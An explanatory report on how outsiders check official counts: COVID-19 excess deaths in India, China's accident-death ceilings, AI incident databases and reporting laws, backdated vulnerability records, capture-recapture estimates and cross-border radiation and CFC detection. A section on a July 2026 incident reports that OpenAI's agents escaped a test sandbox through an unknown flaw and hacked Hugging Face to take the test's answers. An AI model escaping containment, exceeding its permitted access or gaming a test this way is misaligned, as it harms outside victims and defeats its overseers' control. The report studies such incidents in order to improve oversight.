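The WHO estimated that India had 4.74 million excess deaths over two years, the most of any country, with a range of 3.31 to 6.45 million. India's government had reported about 481,000 COVID-19 deaths. Msemburi and colleagues scaled up data from 17 of India's 36 states and territories to the whole country.

In February 2022 India's National Statistical Office (2022) asked the WHO not to release its estimates until it had dealt with the concerns of India and other members. When the WHO published them anyway, the government replied the same day in the Press Information Bureau's *Excess Mortality Estimates by WHO* (2022), complaining that the WHO had taken figures for 17 states from websites and the media and had ignored India's legally grounded register. It also objected to a "one size fits all" model that predicted deaths from temperature and the share of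 positive tests. In IndiaSpend's *India's Objections To WHO COVID-19 Mortality Estimates Are Misleading, Experts Say*, a WHO official answered that the WHO needed those models only for countries without monthly data, and that journalists had obtained India's.

The government's best argument came from the register. Two days before the WHO's release, the government had published the figures for 2020, which showed 8.12 million deaths, only 475,000 more than in 2019. It said that because COVID-19 deaths are a subset of all deaths, the toll could not be many times the reported one. But India's deadliest wave came in April to June 2021, and the figures for that year hadn't been published yet.

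Figures released in May 2025 show that India registered 10.2 million deaths in 2021, 2.1 million more than the year before, according to *India's death toll in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Salvatore, Wahl and Mukherjee, 2025). Applying the 2019 death rate to the 2021 population, the paper calculates 2.4 million excess deaths, against 335,004 reported COVID-19 deaths. Excess deaths were about 43 times the reported toll in the state of Gujarat and less than twice the reported toll in Kerala.

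Better registration could produce a rise like this without any extra deaths. India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare had already made that argument about 2020 in *Final Tally of COVID Deaths in the Country* (2024), telling parliament that the increase in registrations was "not solely attributable to the Pandemic". But the government also maintained that registration in 2020 was 99.9% complete. If so, registration could barely improve in 2021, and the extra 2.1 million people really died. If registration was much less complete, the 2020 figures that the government used against the WHO had missed many deaths.

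The register doesn't fully support the WHO's estimate either. Adding the 2020 increase to Salvatore's figure gives just under 3 million excess deaths, which is below the WHO's range. Before the pandemic the register recorded only 75 to 80% of deaths, so the true excess was probably higher than this total. We can safely conclude that the toll was several times the official count, but not that it was ten times as high.

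According to The Tribune, India's health ministry said that China, Iran, Bangladesh, Syria, Ethiopia and Egypt had also raised questions about the method and the use of unofficial data. India differed from these countries because its government couldn't keep the data secret. Reporters obtained state registers during the pandemic, and the government eventually published, four years late, the national figures that contradicted its account.

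### Gaps with innocent causes

Some governments reported more COVID-19 deaths than there were excess deaths. In *The World Mortality Dataset*, Karlinsky and Kobak (2021) found that excess deaths were 0.6 times the official toll in France and 0.7 times in Belgium, probably because both countries counted suspected cases. *Examining contextual factors contributing to differentials in COVID-19 mortality* reports that excess deaths in the United States were 15% above the official toll, using government figures for both.

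| Country and period | Official COVID-19 deaths | Excess deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Dec 2022 – Jan 2023 | about 81,000, in hospital only | 1.87 million (Xiao and colleagues) | 23 |
| India, 2021 | 335,004 | 2.4 million (Salvatore and colleagues) | 7 |
| Russia, 2020 | 57,015 | 280,000–360,000 (from the rates of Timonin and colleagues) | 5–6 |
| United States, Mar 2020 – Mar 2022 | 958,864 | 1,105,736 (US government) | 1.2 |

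The ratios can't be used to rank governments by honesty. China's is the highest partly because its official figure leaves out everyone who died at home. In India 47% of the people who died in 2021 had no medical attention at the time, so nobody was there to diagnose them. Looking at a count where we know exactly what officials stood to lose helps show whether they were shaping the numbers.

### China's death ceilings

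China introduced provincial ceilings on accidental deaths in 2004, after years of worsening accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces. Each kind of accident had its own ceiling, and exceeding one would hurt officials' chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category.

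Such a break is very unlikely to occur by chance. Suppose a province averages 1,300 accidental deaths a year and has a ceiling of 1,300. Even if every death were independent, the total would typically vary by about 36 (the square root of 1,300) from year to year, and it would exceed the ceiling about half the time. To stay under the ceiling in 98 years out of 100, the province would have to cut its average to about 1,230, and most of its totals would then be well below the ceiling. Real accidents often kill several people at once, so accurate totals would vary even more. A cluster at 1,299 and 1,300 suggests that somebody was adjusting the total.

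A governor who sees the total approaching the ceiling in November could honestly keep it down by shutting the most dangerous mines until January, so that fewer people die. But closing mines controls the total only roughly, and some provinces would still end up a few deaths over by bad luck. It is much easier to hit the exact number by recording a death in January or under another heading. Fisman and Wang say only that the break is "suggestive of manipulation". The break also doesn't show how many deaths are missing, because a province that reports 1,299 may have left out one or 400.

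The ceilings may still have saved lives. Reported accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives. But those incentives also gave more officials a reason to under-report, so the reported counts can't reliably show whether safety improvements or under-reporting had the larger effect.

### Two counts of China's road deaths

China has two official counts of road deaths, one from the police and one from the health authorities, who work from death records and hospitals. *Examining Road Traffic Mortality Status in China* cites research in which the police figure was about half the health departments' figure.

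*Evaluating the Impact of Criminalizing Drunk Driving on Road-Traffic Injuries in Guangzhou* gives two reasons why the police might report too few crashes. Their count excludes, by definition, crashes outside the public road network, and they have yearly reduction targets to meet. The researchers preferred the records of Guangzhou's emergency service, which received almost all traffic injuries and had no such target.

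The gap with the WHO is larger and harder to interpret. In the WHO's 2013 road safety report, China's own figure was 70,134 deaths and the WHO's estimate was 275,983, according to *World Health Organization's estimates of death related to road traffic crashes*. In the 2018 report, the figures were 58,022 and 256,180. China's figure fell by 17% between the two reports and the WHO's by 7%, so the official series showed road deaths falling more than twice as fast as the WHO's estimates did.

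But the WHO's estimate comes from a regression model and has changed a lot. For 2009, another comparison put the police count only about 45% below the WHO's figure, while in the 2013 report the official figure was 75% below. China's own number changes slowly, so most of the shift must have come from the WHO's estimate. The twofold difference between the police and health department counts is better established, because both counted actual deaths. The rest of the gap could be deaths that both missed or an error in the model. Nobody has measured how much of the police shortfall comes from the targets and how much from the definition.

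### Second records for AI incidents

The best evidence against an official toll often came from another office of the same government. Russia's statisticians contradicted its virus centre, Shanghai's registers contradicted the national hospital count, and China's health departments contradicted its police. These offices kept their records for other purposes, and most had less to lose from a high death toll.

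Most AI incidents leave no such record. If an AI agent deletes a company's files or escapes from a test, the only trace may be a log on the developer's own servers. Incidents that injure people, such as self-driving crashes, are easier to check because hospitals and insurers record them too. Excess-death estimates would help only in a catastrophe. Even for the United States, which has excellent death registers, the WHO's estimate for the pandemic ranges from 887,000 to 978,000, so an AI failure that killed 500 hospital patients would be too small to detect. The method also needs several years of stable data to set a baseline, and AI systems change too quickly to provide that data.

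An agreement that penalized countries or companies for exceeding a set number of incidents would give them the same reason to cheat that the ceilings gave Chinese provinces. Fisman and Wang's test could catch some of the cheating if the limit were public and enough companies or provinces reported against it. The test would also work on severity. If a law required reports of every incident that cost more than $1 million, inspectors could look for a suspicious number of incidents costing $990,000.

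Punishing officials for failing to report an incident, but not for the incident itself, would probably be safer. However, officials who aren't punished for accidents have less reason to prevent them. A government that wants both honest counts and pressure to improve could leave the targets with the ministry responsible for AI and give the counting to people who aren't judged by the total, as was the case with Guangzhou's ambulance service.

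## AI incident records and what they miss

No public register records all of a country's AI incidents the way a death register records deaths. The public lists come mostly from the news, so they tend to miss events that journalists don't hear about or that censors keep out of the press. Several governments now require companies to report incidents, but regulators don't publish most of these reports.

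### Lists made from news

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, whose editors review submissions and accept alleged harms and near misses that involve an AI system. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor in which software labels news articles as AI incidents and writes a short explanation of each decision. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the monitor. Both aim to cover the whole world and most kinds of AI, so the sixfold difference must come largely from how people and software compile them.

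*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents by May 2024. The eight news sites that supplied the most reports, led by the *Guardian*, were all American or British. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and that almost all of their sources are in English. The database can therefore easily miss a story in a Chinese provincial newspaper, even if the story was never censored.

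Agarwal and Nene also counted incidents by country in a similar list, the AIAAIC Repository. Of its 905 incidents, 424 concerned the United States alone, 59 Britain, 53 China and 21 India. China's count was lower than Britain's, though China has about twenty times as many people. This is weak evidence of concealment, because a low count can arise without much censorship. India has about as many people as China, a freer press and many newspapers in English, and its count was lower still.

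These figures describe only the incidents on the list. Nobody can calculate what share of each country's real incidents it captures, because nobody knows the real total. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from these three sources, but didn't record the country of each one and warns against treating its figures as global. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, and they list more incidents for OpenAI than for any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That could reflect OpenAI's fame and its number of users as much as its conduct.

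Mengesha and colleagues separate the three things that a raw count mixes together:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose that AI use in a country doubles, incidents per use fall by 20%, and the share of incidents recorded on the list rises from 10% to 15%. Recorded incidents would rise to 2.4 times their old level, even though AI had become safer. Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking at trends, because a constant bias affects both years equally and cancels out. This is sensible where the press works in much the same way from year to year, but risky for an opaque government, which can tighten censorship just when incidents become more common.

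A search of the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, found two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from three entries that each described many cases. One of these entries was based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, and a company that had published nothing would have looked far safer.

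The number of articles linked to an entry is also a poor guide to how well journalists have confirmed it. The OECD monitor's entry *China Delays Mass Production of Self-Driving Cars After Fatal AI Crash* links to eight articles published after a crash in China killed three students in a car using assisted driving. All eight came from outlets outside China, and four had the same headline, so those four were probably reprints of one story.

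### Reports that go to regulators

Companies know about incidents that never make the news, and a few governments have begun to require companies to report them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) listed China, the European Union, California and South Korea as the only jurisdictions with such rules for general-purpose AI in November 2025. Mengesha and colleagues, writing six months later, left out China and South Korea. The disagreement about China is probably over what counts as an incident.

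China's 2023 generative AI measures require companies to remove illegal content that their systems produce, retrain the model if necessary, and report the content and any misuse by users to the authorities. The deep-synthesis provisions, which cover AI-made images, audio and video, require companies to keep records of illegal or harmful material and report it to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that the generative AI measures don't directly address catastrophic risks. Under these two sets of rules, a company would probably have to report a chatbot that insulted the leadership, but might not have to report an AI agent that deleted a hospital's files. Cybersecurity incident rules in force since November 2025 may cover some cases like the hospital one, but those reports also go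 to the authorities, not the public. The Chinese government could therefore have a much fuller record of AI incidents than any outsider, though that record would be most complete on forbidden speech.

The European Union asks for the most detail. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models and sign its code of practice must send the EU's AI Office a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They have to describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. Under the AI Act, reports about high-risk systems, such as some medical or hiring software, will go to national authorities instead. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. The Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks for reporting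 serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information for any of the five companies.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's takes effect in 2027. All three define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm, and one of those requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The public would learn of a disaster that large even without a reporting law. The reports need to include little more than a date and a short summary, and Mengesha and colleagues note that neither California nor New York requires anyone to publish them.

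### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to take the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

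Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report any of this. The breach injured nobody, so it could only fall into the fourth category, which applies only when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and the event must show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

It is unclear whether the agents deceived anyone, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether they tried to hide getting past its restrictions. The second condition is easier to meet, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill inside the sandbox and, as far as anyone knows, didn't plan for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the third the hardest to satisfy, since the damage was so far from a mass-casualty event. That is disputable, because models that escape and attack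 an outside company without instructions seem like fairly direct evidence of the kind of risk the laws address. But a company's lawyers would only have to show that one condition wasn't met.

The rule is also circular, because regulators would need the details of an incident to decide whether the company had to report it, and the report is supposed to give them those details. If the agents had broken into another of OpenAI's own servers, there would have been no outside victim to announce it, and OpenAI might not have reported it to anyone. California could therefore truthfully announce no critical safety incidents for a year in which several events like this one took place. Some state laws also restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, so a federal government that has promised to warn other countries may not know about an incident itself.

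### The Hello crash in Hunan

On the morning of 6 December 2025, a self-driving taxi operated by Hello, a company best known for shared bicycles, hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, a city in China's Hunan province. Bystanders and police lifted the car to free one of them, and videos of the rescue spread online. Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) cites an industry insider who described it as possibly the first robotaxi crash in China known to have caused serious injury.

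The police and the company released very little information. Zhang reports in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* that the traffic police confirmed to a Chinese news outlet that they had received an emergency call at about 10 a.m. and sent officers. Hospital workers said they had treated two people. Hello's customer service said the company was cooperating with the investigation and had suspended operations. Five days after the crash, Hello had issued no statement and the authorities had published no accident report.

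Chinese journalists found out much more. In *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, Zhou and Lin reported residents' accounts of slick roads after days of street-sprinkling. They quoted a former employee who said the team relied heavily on off-the-shelf technology. They also described an earlier collision on 28 November, after which a passenger said her Hello taxi had hit another vehicle and driven on for about 200 metres to her destination, although Chinese law requires drivers to stop immediately.

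Hello's local manager had said that remote drivers could take over the cars at any time. The passenger noticed no sign that anyone had done so, but customer service later told her that a safety operator had intervened. The company's logs could probably show whether one did, but passengers and reporters can't read them. Outsiders would face the same problem, on a much larger scale, in checking a government's promise that its AI is always under human control.

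Zhou and Lin, Zhang, and The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration* don't mention any removal of articles or videos, and the footage was still circulating when Zhang wrote. That doesn't rule out censorship, but if censors intervened, they left most of the story in place. An official explanation is missing. In early 2026 The Wire China reported that the cause was still unclear and that Hello had not publicly addressed the crash. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026) records that the police collected evidence from the company and commissioned tests of the car, but it gives no results.

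Officials did suspend Hello's service in Zhuzhou, which was still suspended in June 2026, and they reportedly asked all robotaxi operators to report how they respond to accidents, according to Ngo (2025) in *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care*. They reacted much more strongly after more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis froze in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. China suspended new permits nationwide, according to Gioino (2026) in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. Two weeks later, three ministries called for nationwide self-inspections, according to Bamboo Works' *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis*. An opaque government can evidently respond to an accident without explaining it, and outsiders may learn more from a sudden suspension of permits than from official statements.

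The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, cited the Hunan crash as an example of economic and strategic goals overriding safety in practice. One crash is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and American companies have hidden information too. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian more than six metres. American regulators penalized Cruise for initially failing to disclose the dragging and eventually put the omission on the public record. Nobody outside the Hunan investigation, however, can tell whether Hello left anything out. Parts of the Chinese state also now have a financial stake in Hello's robotaxi business. Yicai's *Hello Robotaxi Arm Raises USD100 Million to Build 10,000-GPU Computing Cluster* (2026) reports that the business raised about $100 million in September 2026 in a round led by a unit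 of a state-owned investment company in Shanghai.

The OECD's monitor has two entries for the crash. *Robotaxi Accident in Zhuzhou Injures Two Pedestrians, Sparks Regulatory Concerns* (OECD, 2025) is dated two days after it. *AI Failures in Hellobike* (OECD, 2025), dated a week later, combines the crash with power failures in Hello's electric scooters. The AI Incident Database had no entry until 18 June 2026, more than six months after the crash, so anyone who compared the two lists that May would probably have found it only on the OECD's. This crash was easy to record because it happened on a public street in daylight with people filming.

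### Backdated entries in a Chinese database

An accurate record of an incident can also be changed later. The best-documented example concerns the databases of known software flaws that governments publish so that users can repair the flaws before hackers exploit them. An office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, runs the Chinese database. The ministry has an obvious reason to delay publishing a flaw that it could use for spying.

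In November 2017, the cybersecurity company Recorded Future published *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, which looked for such delays. The Chinese database was usually faster than the American one, taking 13 days on average to list a newly disclosed flaw, compared with 33. But of 17,940 flaws, 268 appeared in the American database within six days and in the Chinese one only after more than 28. Of these 268, 43% were severe, compared with about a third of all flaws. One of the 268, a flaw in Microsoft Office, took 57 days to appear in the Chinese database, and a suspected Chinese hacking group was using it during that time.

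Recorded Future concluded that the ministry was probably holding back flaws it might want to exploit, but some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. Of 32 flaws used by malware linked to Chinese hacking groups, 31 appeared first in the American database. But so did 11 of 13 flaws used by a group associated with the US National Security Agency. The American database may have been quick to list flaws that hackers of any nationality were using.

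The Chinese database responded by backdating its late entries. When Recorded Future checked again in February 2018, 267 of the 268 had new publication dates, on average 57 days earlier than before. The date for the Microsoft Office flaw had moved from 7 June to 13 April 2017, one day after the American listing. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* includes screenshots from before and after. Recorded Future then found 75 more late entries from outside the period of its first study, and 72 of them had also been backdated. It found no changes in a sample of ordinary entries.

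A routine correction would presumably have affected ordinary entries as well, so somebody must have picked out the suspicious ones and altered them. This is strong evidence that the database's operators wanted to hide the delays. It is weaker evidence about why the delays occurred, because officials might also want to hide plain slowness. The false dates could hurt people who relied on them. If hackers had used the Office flaw against a company on 15 May 2017, the altered record would make it look as if the company had ignored a month's warning, when in fact the Chinese database hadn't yet listed the flaw.

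Recorded Future caught the changes because it had kept dated copies. Outsiders could do the same with any government's published AI incident record. A government that didn't want to publish its record could still publish a cryptographic hash of it each month, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is edited even slightly. Inspectors who later gained access to the record could use the hashes to check that nobody had rewritten old entries. The hashes wouldn't reveal incidents that officials had never recorded.

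### Estimating the incidents that no list contains

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal how much both have missed. Biologists use the same idea to count fish. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose that one list has 60 AI incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear on both:

| | On list B | Not on list B |
|---|---|---|
| On list A | 12 | 48 |
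| Not on list A | 28 | unknown |

The lists contain 88 different incidents between them. List B includes 12 of the 60 incidents on list A, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all incidents, its 40 entries imply a total of 200:

estimated total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

That would leave 112 incidents on neither list. Because the lists share only 12 incidents, chance alone would typically shift the estimate by about 40 in either direction.

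The method assumes that an incident on list A is no more likely than any other to be on list B. Lists made from news reports break this assumption, because prominent incidents tend to get onto both lists and obscure ones onto neither. Suppose there are 500 incidents, 100 prominent and 400 obscure. List A has 50 of the prominent ones and list B has 30, with 15 in common. Each list also has 10 obscure incidents, with none in common. The lists again have 60 and 40 entries, but the overlap is now 15 and the estimate is 160, less than a third of the true number.

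Lists also contain entries copied from each other. By May 2024, the AIAAIC Repository had submitted 25 incidents to the AI Incident Database. Under the EU's code, companies are told to monitor incident databases and media reports, so even the confidential reports in Brussels may partly repeat the public lists. Copying increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, while matching errors usually reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. If researchers recognized only 6 of the 12 shared incidents, perhaps because one list had merged a car crash with some scooter faults, they would estimate 400 incidents instead of 200.

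Censorship does more damage, because it can keep an incident off every list at once. Let *N* be the true number of incidents and *C* the number that censors keep out of the news entirely. If list A captures a share *a* of the remaining incidents, and list B independently captures a share *b*, then:

entries on list A = *a*(*N* − *C*)

entries on list B = *b*(*N* − *C*)

entries on both = *ab*(*N* − *C*)

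Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *N* − *C*, so the method estimates only the incidents that had some chance of reaching the news. Suppose a country had 500 incidents and its censors hid 300. If list A captured 30% of the other 200 and list B captured 20%, they would have 60 and 40 entries with 12 in common, as in the first example, and the estimate would be 200. If the censors had hidden 3,000 incidents instead of 300, the lists and the estimate would be the same.

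Researchers would need a source that censors can't remove incidents from, such as claims paid by foreign insurers, and it would have to include some of the hidden incidents. A third or fourth list of incidents wouldn't help if it came from the same censored press.

Overlapping lists could be more useful for checking what a government declares under an agreement. If outsiders know of 20 incidents in a country and its government declares 15 of them, it is probably declaring about three quarters of all its incidents, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about half to nine tenths. This works only if the government doesn't know which 20 incidents the outsiders have. A government that wanted to hide its failures would still declare everything that had already been in the news, so a comparison with public databases would make it look almost fully candid. The outsiders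 would need incidents they had learned about privately, and they could use each one only once, because confronting the government with it would reveal that they knew.

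## Physical traces that cross borders

Wind can carry radioactive dust or industrial gases into other countries even when censors keep an accident out of the newspapers. Foreign laboratories have exposed several releases that a government hid, denied or never reported. Detecting a release is much easier than finding its source, and even a precise location doesn't show who was responsible or who knew. The four cases below are ordered by how much outsiders could prove on their own, from least to most.

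### Chernobyl and Nyonoksa

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government at first announced nothing. More than 1,000 km away, staff at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant found radioactive particles on workers and looked for a leak there before realizing that the contamination had come from the air outside. Two days after the explosion, the Soviet government publicly acknowledged the accident.

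Forsmark had sensitive instruments to catch its own leaks, and nobody in Moscow could tamper with them. But the alarm showed only that radioactive material had arrived from somewhere. The wind direction and mixture of substances could point to a Soviet reactor, but Moscow admitted the accident before outsiders had to prove which one.

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian navy test range near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five specialists. A Norwegian station that records infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear, picked up the blast. The explosion also appeared in seismic data, so it must have been in contact with the ground or water. Outsiders therefore knew its time and approximate location without Russia's help.

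Experts outside Russia needed Russian data to work out what had exploded. Russian officials first denied that radioactive material was involved, then said that an "isotope power source" for a rocket engine had failed in a test. Roshydromet, Russia's weather service, reported that radiation in the nearby city of Severodvinsk had peaked at 4 to 16 times the normal level, and published a list of the isotopes it had found there. Isotopes are variants of an element with different masses, and the radioactive ones decay at known rates. The Norwegian nuclear safety expert Nils Bøhmer said the list proved that a reactor was involved. One of the isotopes, barium-139, loses half its radioactivity in under an hour and a half, so it must have formed very recently. A battery that runs on the heat of a long-lived isotope wouldn't produce it.

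Foreign air filters provided almost no further evidence. One in Norway, over 800 km away, caught a trace of radioactive iodine in the days after the explosion, but Norwegian stations detect iodine six to eight times a year and usually can't identify the source. Several stations inside Russia then stopped sending data to the international network that monitors for nuclear tests. Stations sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, but several failing within days of a nuclear accident would be quite a coincidence. The interruption suggested that Russia was hiding something but didn't show what. American officials said the explosion happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed, but the analyst Michael Kofman thought it probably involved a different weapon. The Kremlin said it would not publish its investigation.

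### Tracing a radioactive cloud to the Urals

Outsiders learned far more about a release in 2017, although the government concerned never admitted it. On 2 October a laboratory in Milan reported airborne ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that forms in nuclear fuel. It sent the report to the Ring of Five, an informal network through which scientists in 22 countries share measurements of radioactivity in the air. Laboratories in Austria, Norway and the Czech Republic reported it the same day. The amounts were harmless, but nobody had detected the isotope in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl. On 7 October the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked 43 countries for their measurements and any known source, and none declared an accident.

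In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019), Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues compiled more than 1,100 measurements of air and about 200 of fallout on the ground. They first had to make the air measurements comparable, because stations ran their filters for different lengths of time. If a cloud containing 70 units of ruthenium per cubic metre passes over a town for one day, a filter run for that day gives a reading of 70, and one run for the whole week gives a reading of 10. Romania changed its filters every few hours and reported the highest level in Europe, so some people suggested that the release had happened there. When Masson and colleagues converted all the readings to seven-day averages, Romania no longer stood out. The cloud had also reached many Romanian stations at once, across a front about 600 km wide, and it could only have spread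 that far after travelling a long way.

Masson and colleagues then used weather records to trace back the air that reached the Romanian town of Zimnicea on 30 September, calculating a path for every three hours of that day. The air had come from Russia by way of Ukraine, and two of the paths passed very close to Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the southern Urals, on 25 or 26 September. This is only suggestive, because each path is thousands of kilometres long and crosses many other places, and small errors in the wind data grow as the calculation goes further back.

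A better test compares candidate sources. For each possible site, a weather model can calculate *h*ᵢ, the concentration that station *i* would measure if the site released one unit of ruthenium. If the site actually released *q* units, then the measured concentration *c*ᵢ is, in simplified form:

*c*ᵢ = *q* × *h*ᵢ + error

For each site, the analyst finds the value of *q* that best fits the measurements and checks how much error remains. Suppose three stations measured 40, 19 and 11. If one unit released at site A would give readings of 4, 2 and 1, a release of about 10 units there fits all three measurements well. If one unit released at site B would give readings of 1, 2 and 4, no release there fits all three well. The calculation therefore estimates both the place and the size of the release.

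*Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium* describes a more elaborate version that IRSN, the French radiation safety institute, used during the event. IRSN quickly identified the southern Urals as the most likely origin. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* separately placed the source between the Volga and the Urals. The estimated release was 250 terabecquerels, or 250 trillion radioactive decays per second. An explosion at a Siberian nuclear plant in 1993 had released about half a terabecquerel of the same isotope.

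The winds indicated a region, and the material narrowed down the kind of facility. A damaged reactor releases many radioactive substances, but the filters held only ruthenium. That fits a plant that reprocesses used fuel, where ruthenium can escape as a gas. Hospitals use ruthenium-106 to treat eye tumours, but the release would have required about 25 million typical medical sources.

A second isotope, ruthenium-103, gave the age of the fuel because it decays faster than ruthenium-106, and the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 falls by half about every 44 days. The measured ratio implied that the fuel had left its reactor only 530 to 590 days earlier, while reprocessing plants usually wait three years or more. A possible reason for using fresher fuel is that Mayak had accepted an order for an unusually compact and radioactive cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy, which it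 cancelled shortly after the release. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, examined a filter from Vienna. The stable ruthenium isotopes on it matched used fuel from a Russian type of civilian reactor, which Mayak routinely reprocesses, and didn't match fuel used to produce plutonium for weapons.

### Russia's denials

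Regional officials in the Urals ruled out a release on 9 October. In November Roshydromet said it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September, and Mayak immediately replied that it wasn't the source. In December Russian officials suggested that a satellite carrying a ruthenium battery had burned up in the atmosphere. But no satellite had gone missing, and a satellite would have left more ruthenium at high altitude, while mountain stations measured less than stations in the valleys.

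Russian officials made a better argument when they said that a leak at ground level would have left a trail of ruthenium, according to Associated Press' *Russia claims radioactivity spike not due to nuclear plant* (2017). A senior Russian nuclear scientist added that the soil around Mayak would have contained hundreds of thousands of times the normal amount. When a French non-governmental organization took eight soil samples near Mayak, only one showed ruthenium contamination. Masson and colleagues concede that this was less than one might expect from such a large release. But the samplers couldn't get closer than about 16 km, and eight samples could easily miss a narrow trail. Ruthenium also fell between 26 and 28 September at Bugulma, 530 km from Mayak in the same direction as the contaminated sample, which is about when and where a cloud from Mayak should have passed.

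A Russian research institute also set up an international commission. It agreed that about 100 terabecquerels had escaped, according to Hopp and colleagues, but concluded in April 2018 that there weren't enough data to verify any explanation of the origin. Physics World's *Experts point to Russia as source of radioactive ruthenium leak* quotes a defender of the commission who saw "no reason to revise" its conclusions after the later research.

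The evidence that the release came from the southern Urals is very strong, while the evidence that it came from Mayak in particular is good but circumstantial. If it came from the Urals, Russia's denial to the IAEA was false. Air measurements cannot show what Moscow knew, however, and the officials who made the denial may have been repeating what Mayak told them.

### A banned gas from eastern China

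CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end production by 2010 and to report any that continued. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, so the amount in the air should have been falling faster and faster as old foam leaked less. Instead, measurements at remote sites showed that the decline slowed by about half after 2012 (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*).

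The amount in the air depends on how much people emit and how much breaks down, so emissions can be calculated:

emissions = amount in the air ÷ average lifetime + yearly change in the amount

The air held roughly 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, which lasts about 57.5 years on average, so about 94,000 tonnes broke down each year. If the total fell by only about 25,000 tonnes a year, somebody must have been adding about 69,000. Montzka and colleagues' more careful estimate is 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 for 2002 to 2012.

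Some of that increase could be an artefact, because CFC-11 breaks down high in the atmosphere and a change in air circulation can slow the process. Montzka and colleagues simulated this and found it might explain up to half of the apparent increase. The circulation change didn't explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by 50%, which fits new emissions in the north. After 2012, CFC-11 at an observatory in Hawaii also began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, because the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

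Remote stations are good for measuring the global total, but the gas is well mixed by the time it reaches them. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced the source using stations much closer to it, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The researchers combined the concentrations in passing plumes with weather data, much as the ruthenium researchers had done. Their own account in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, reports that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

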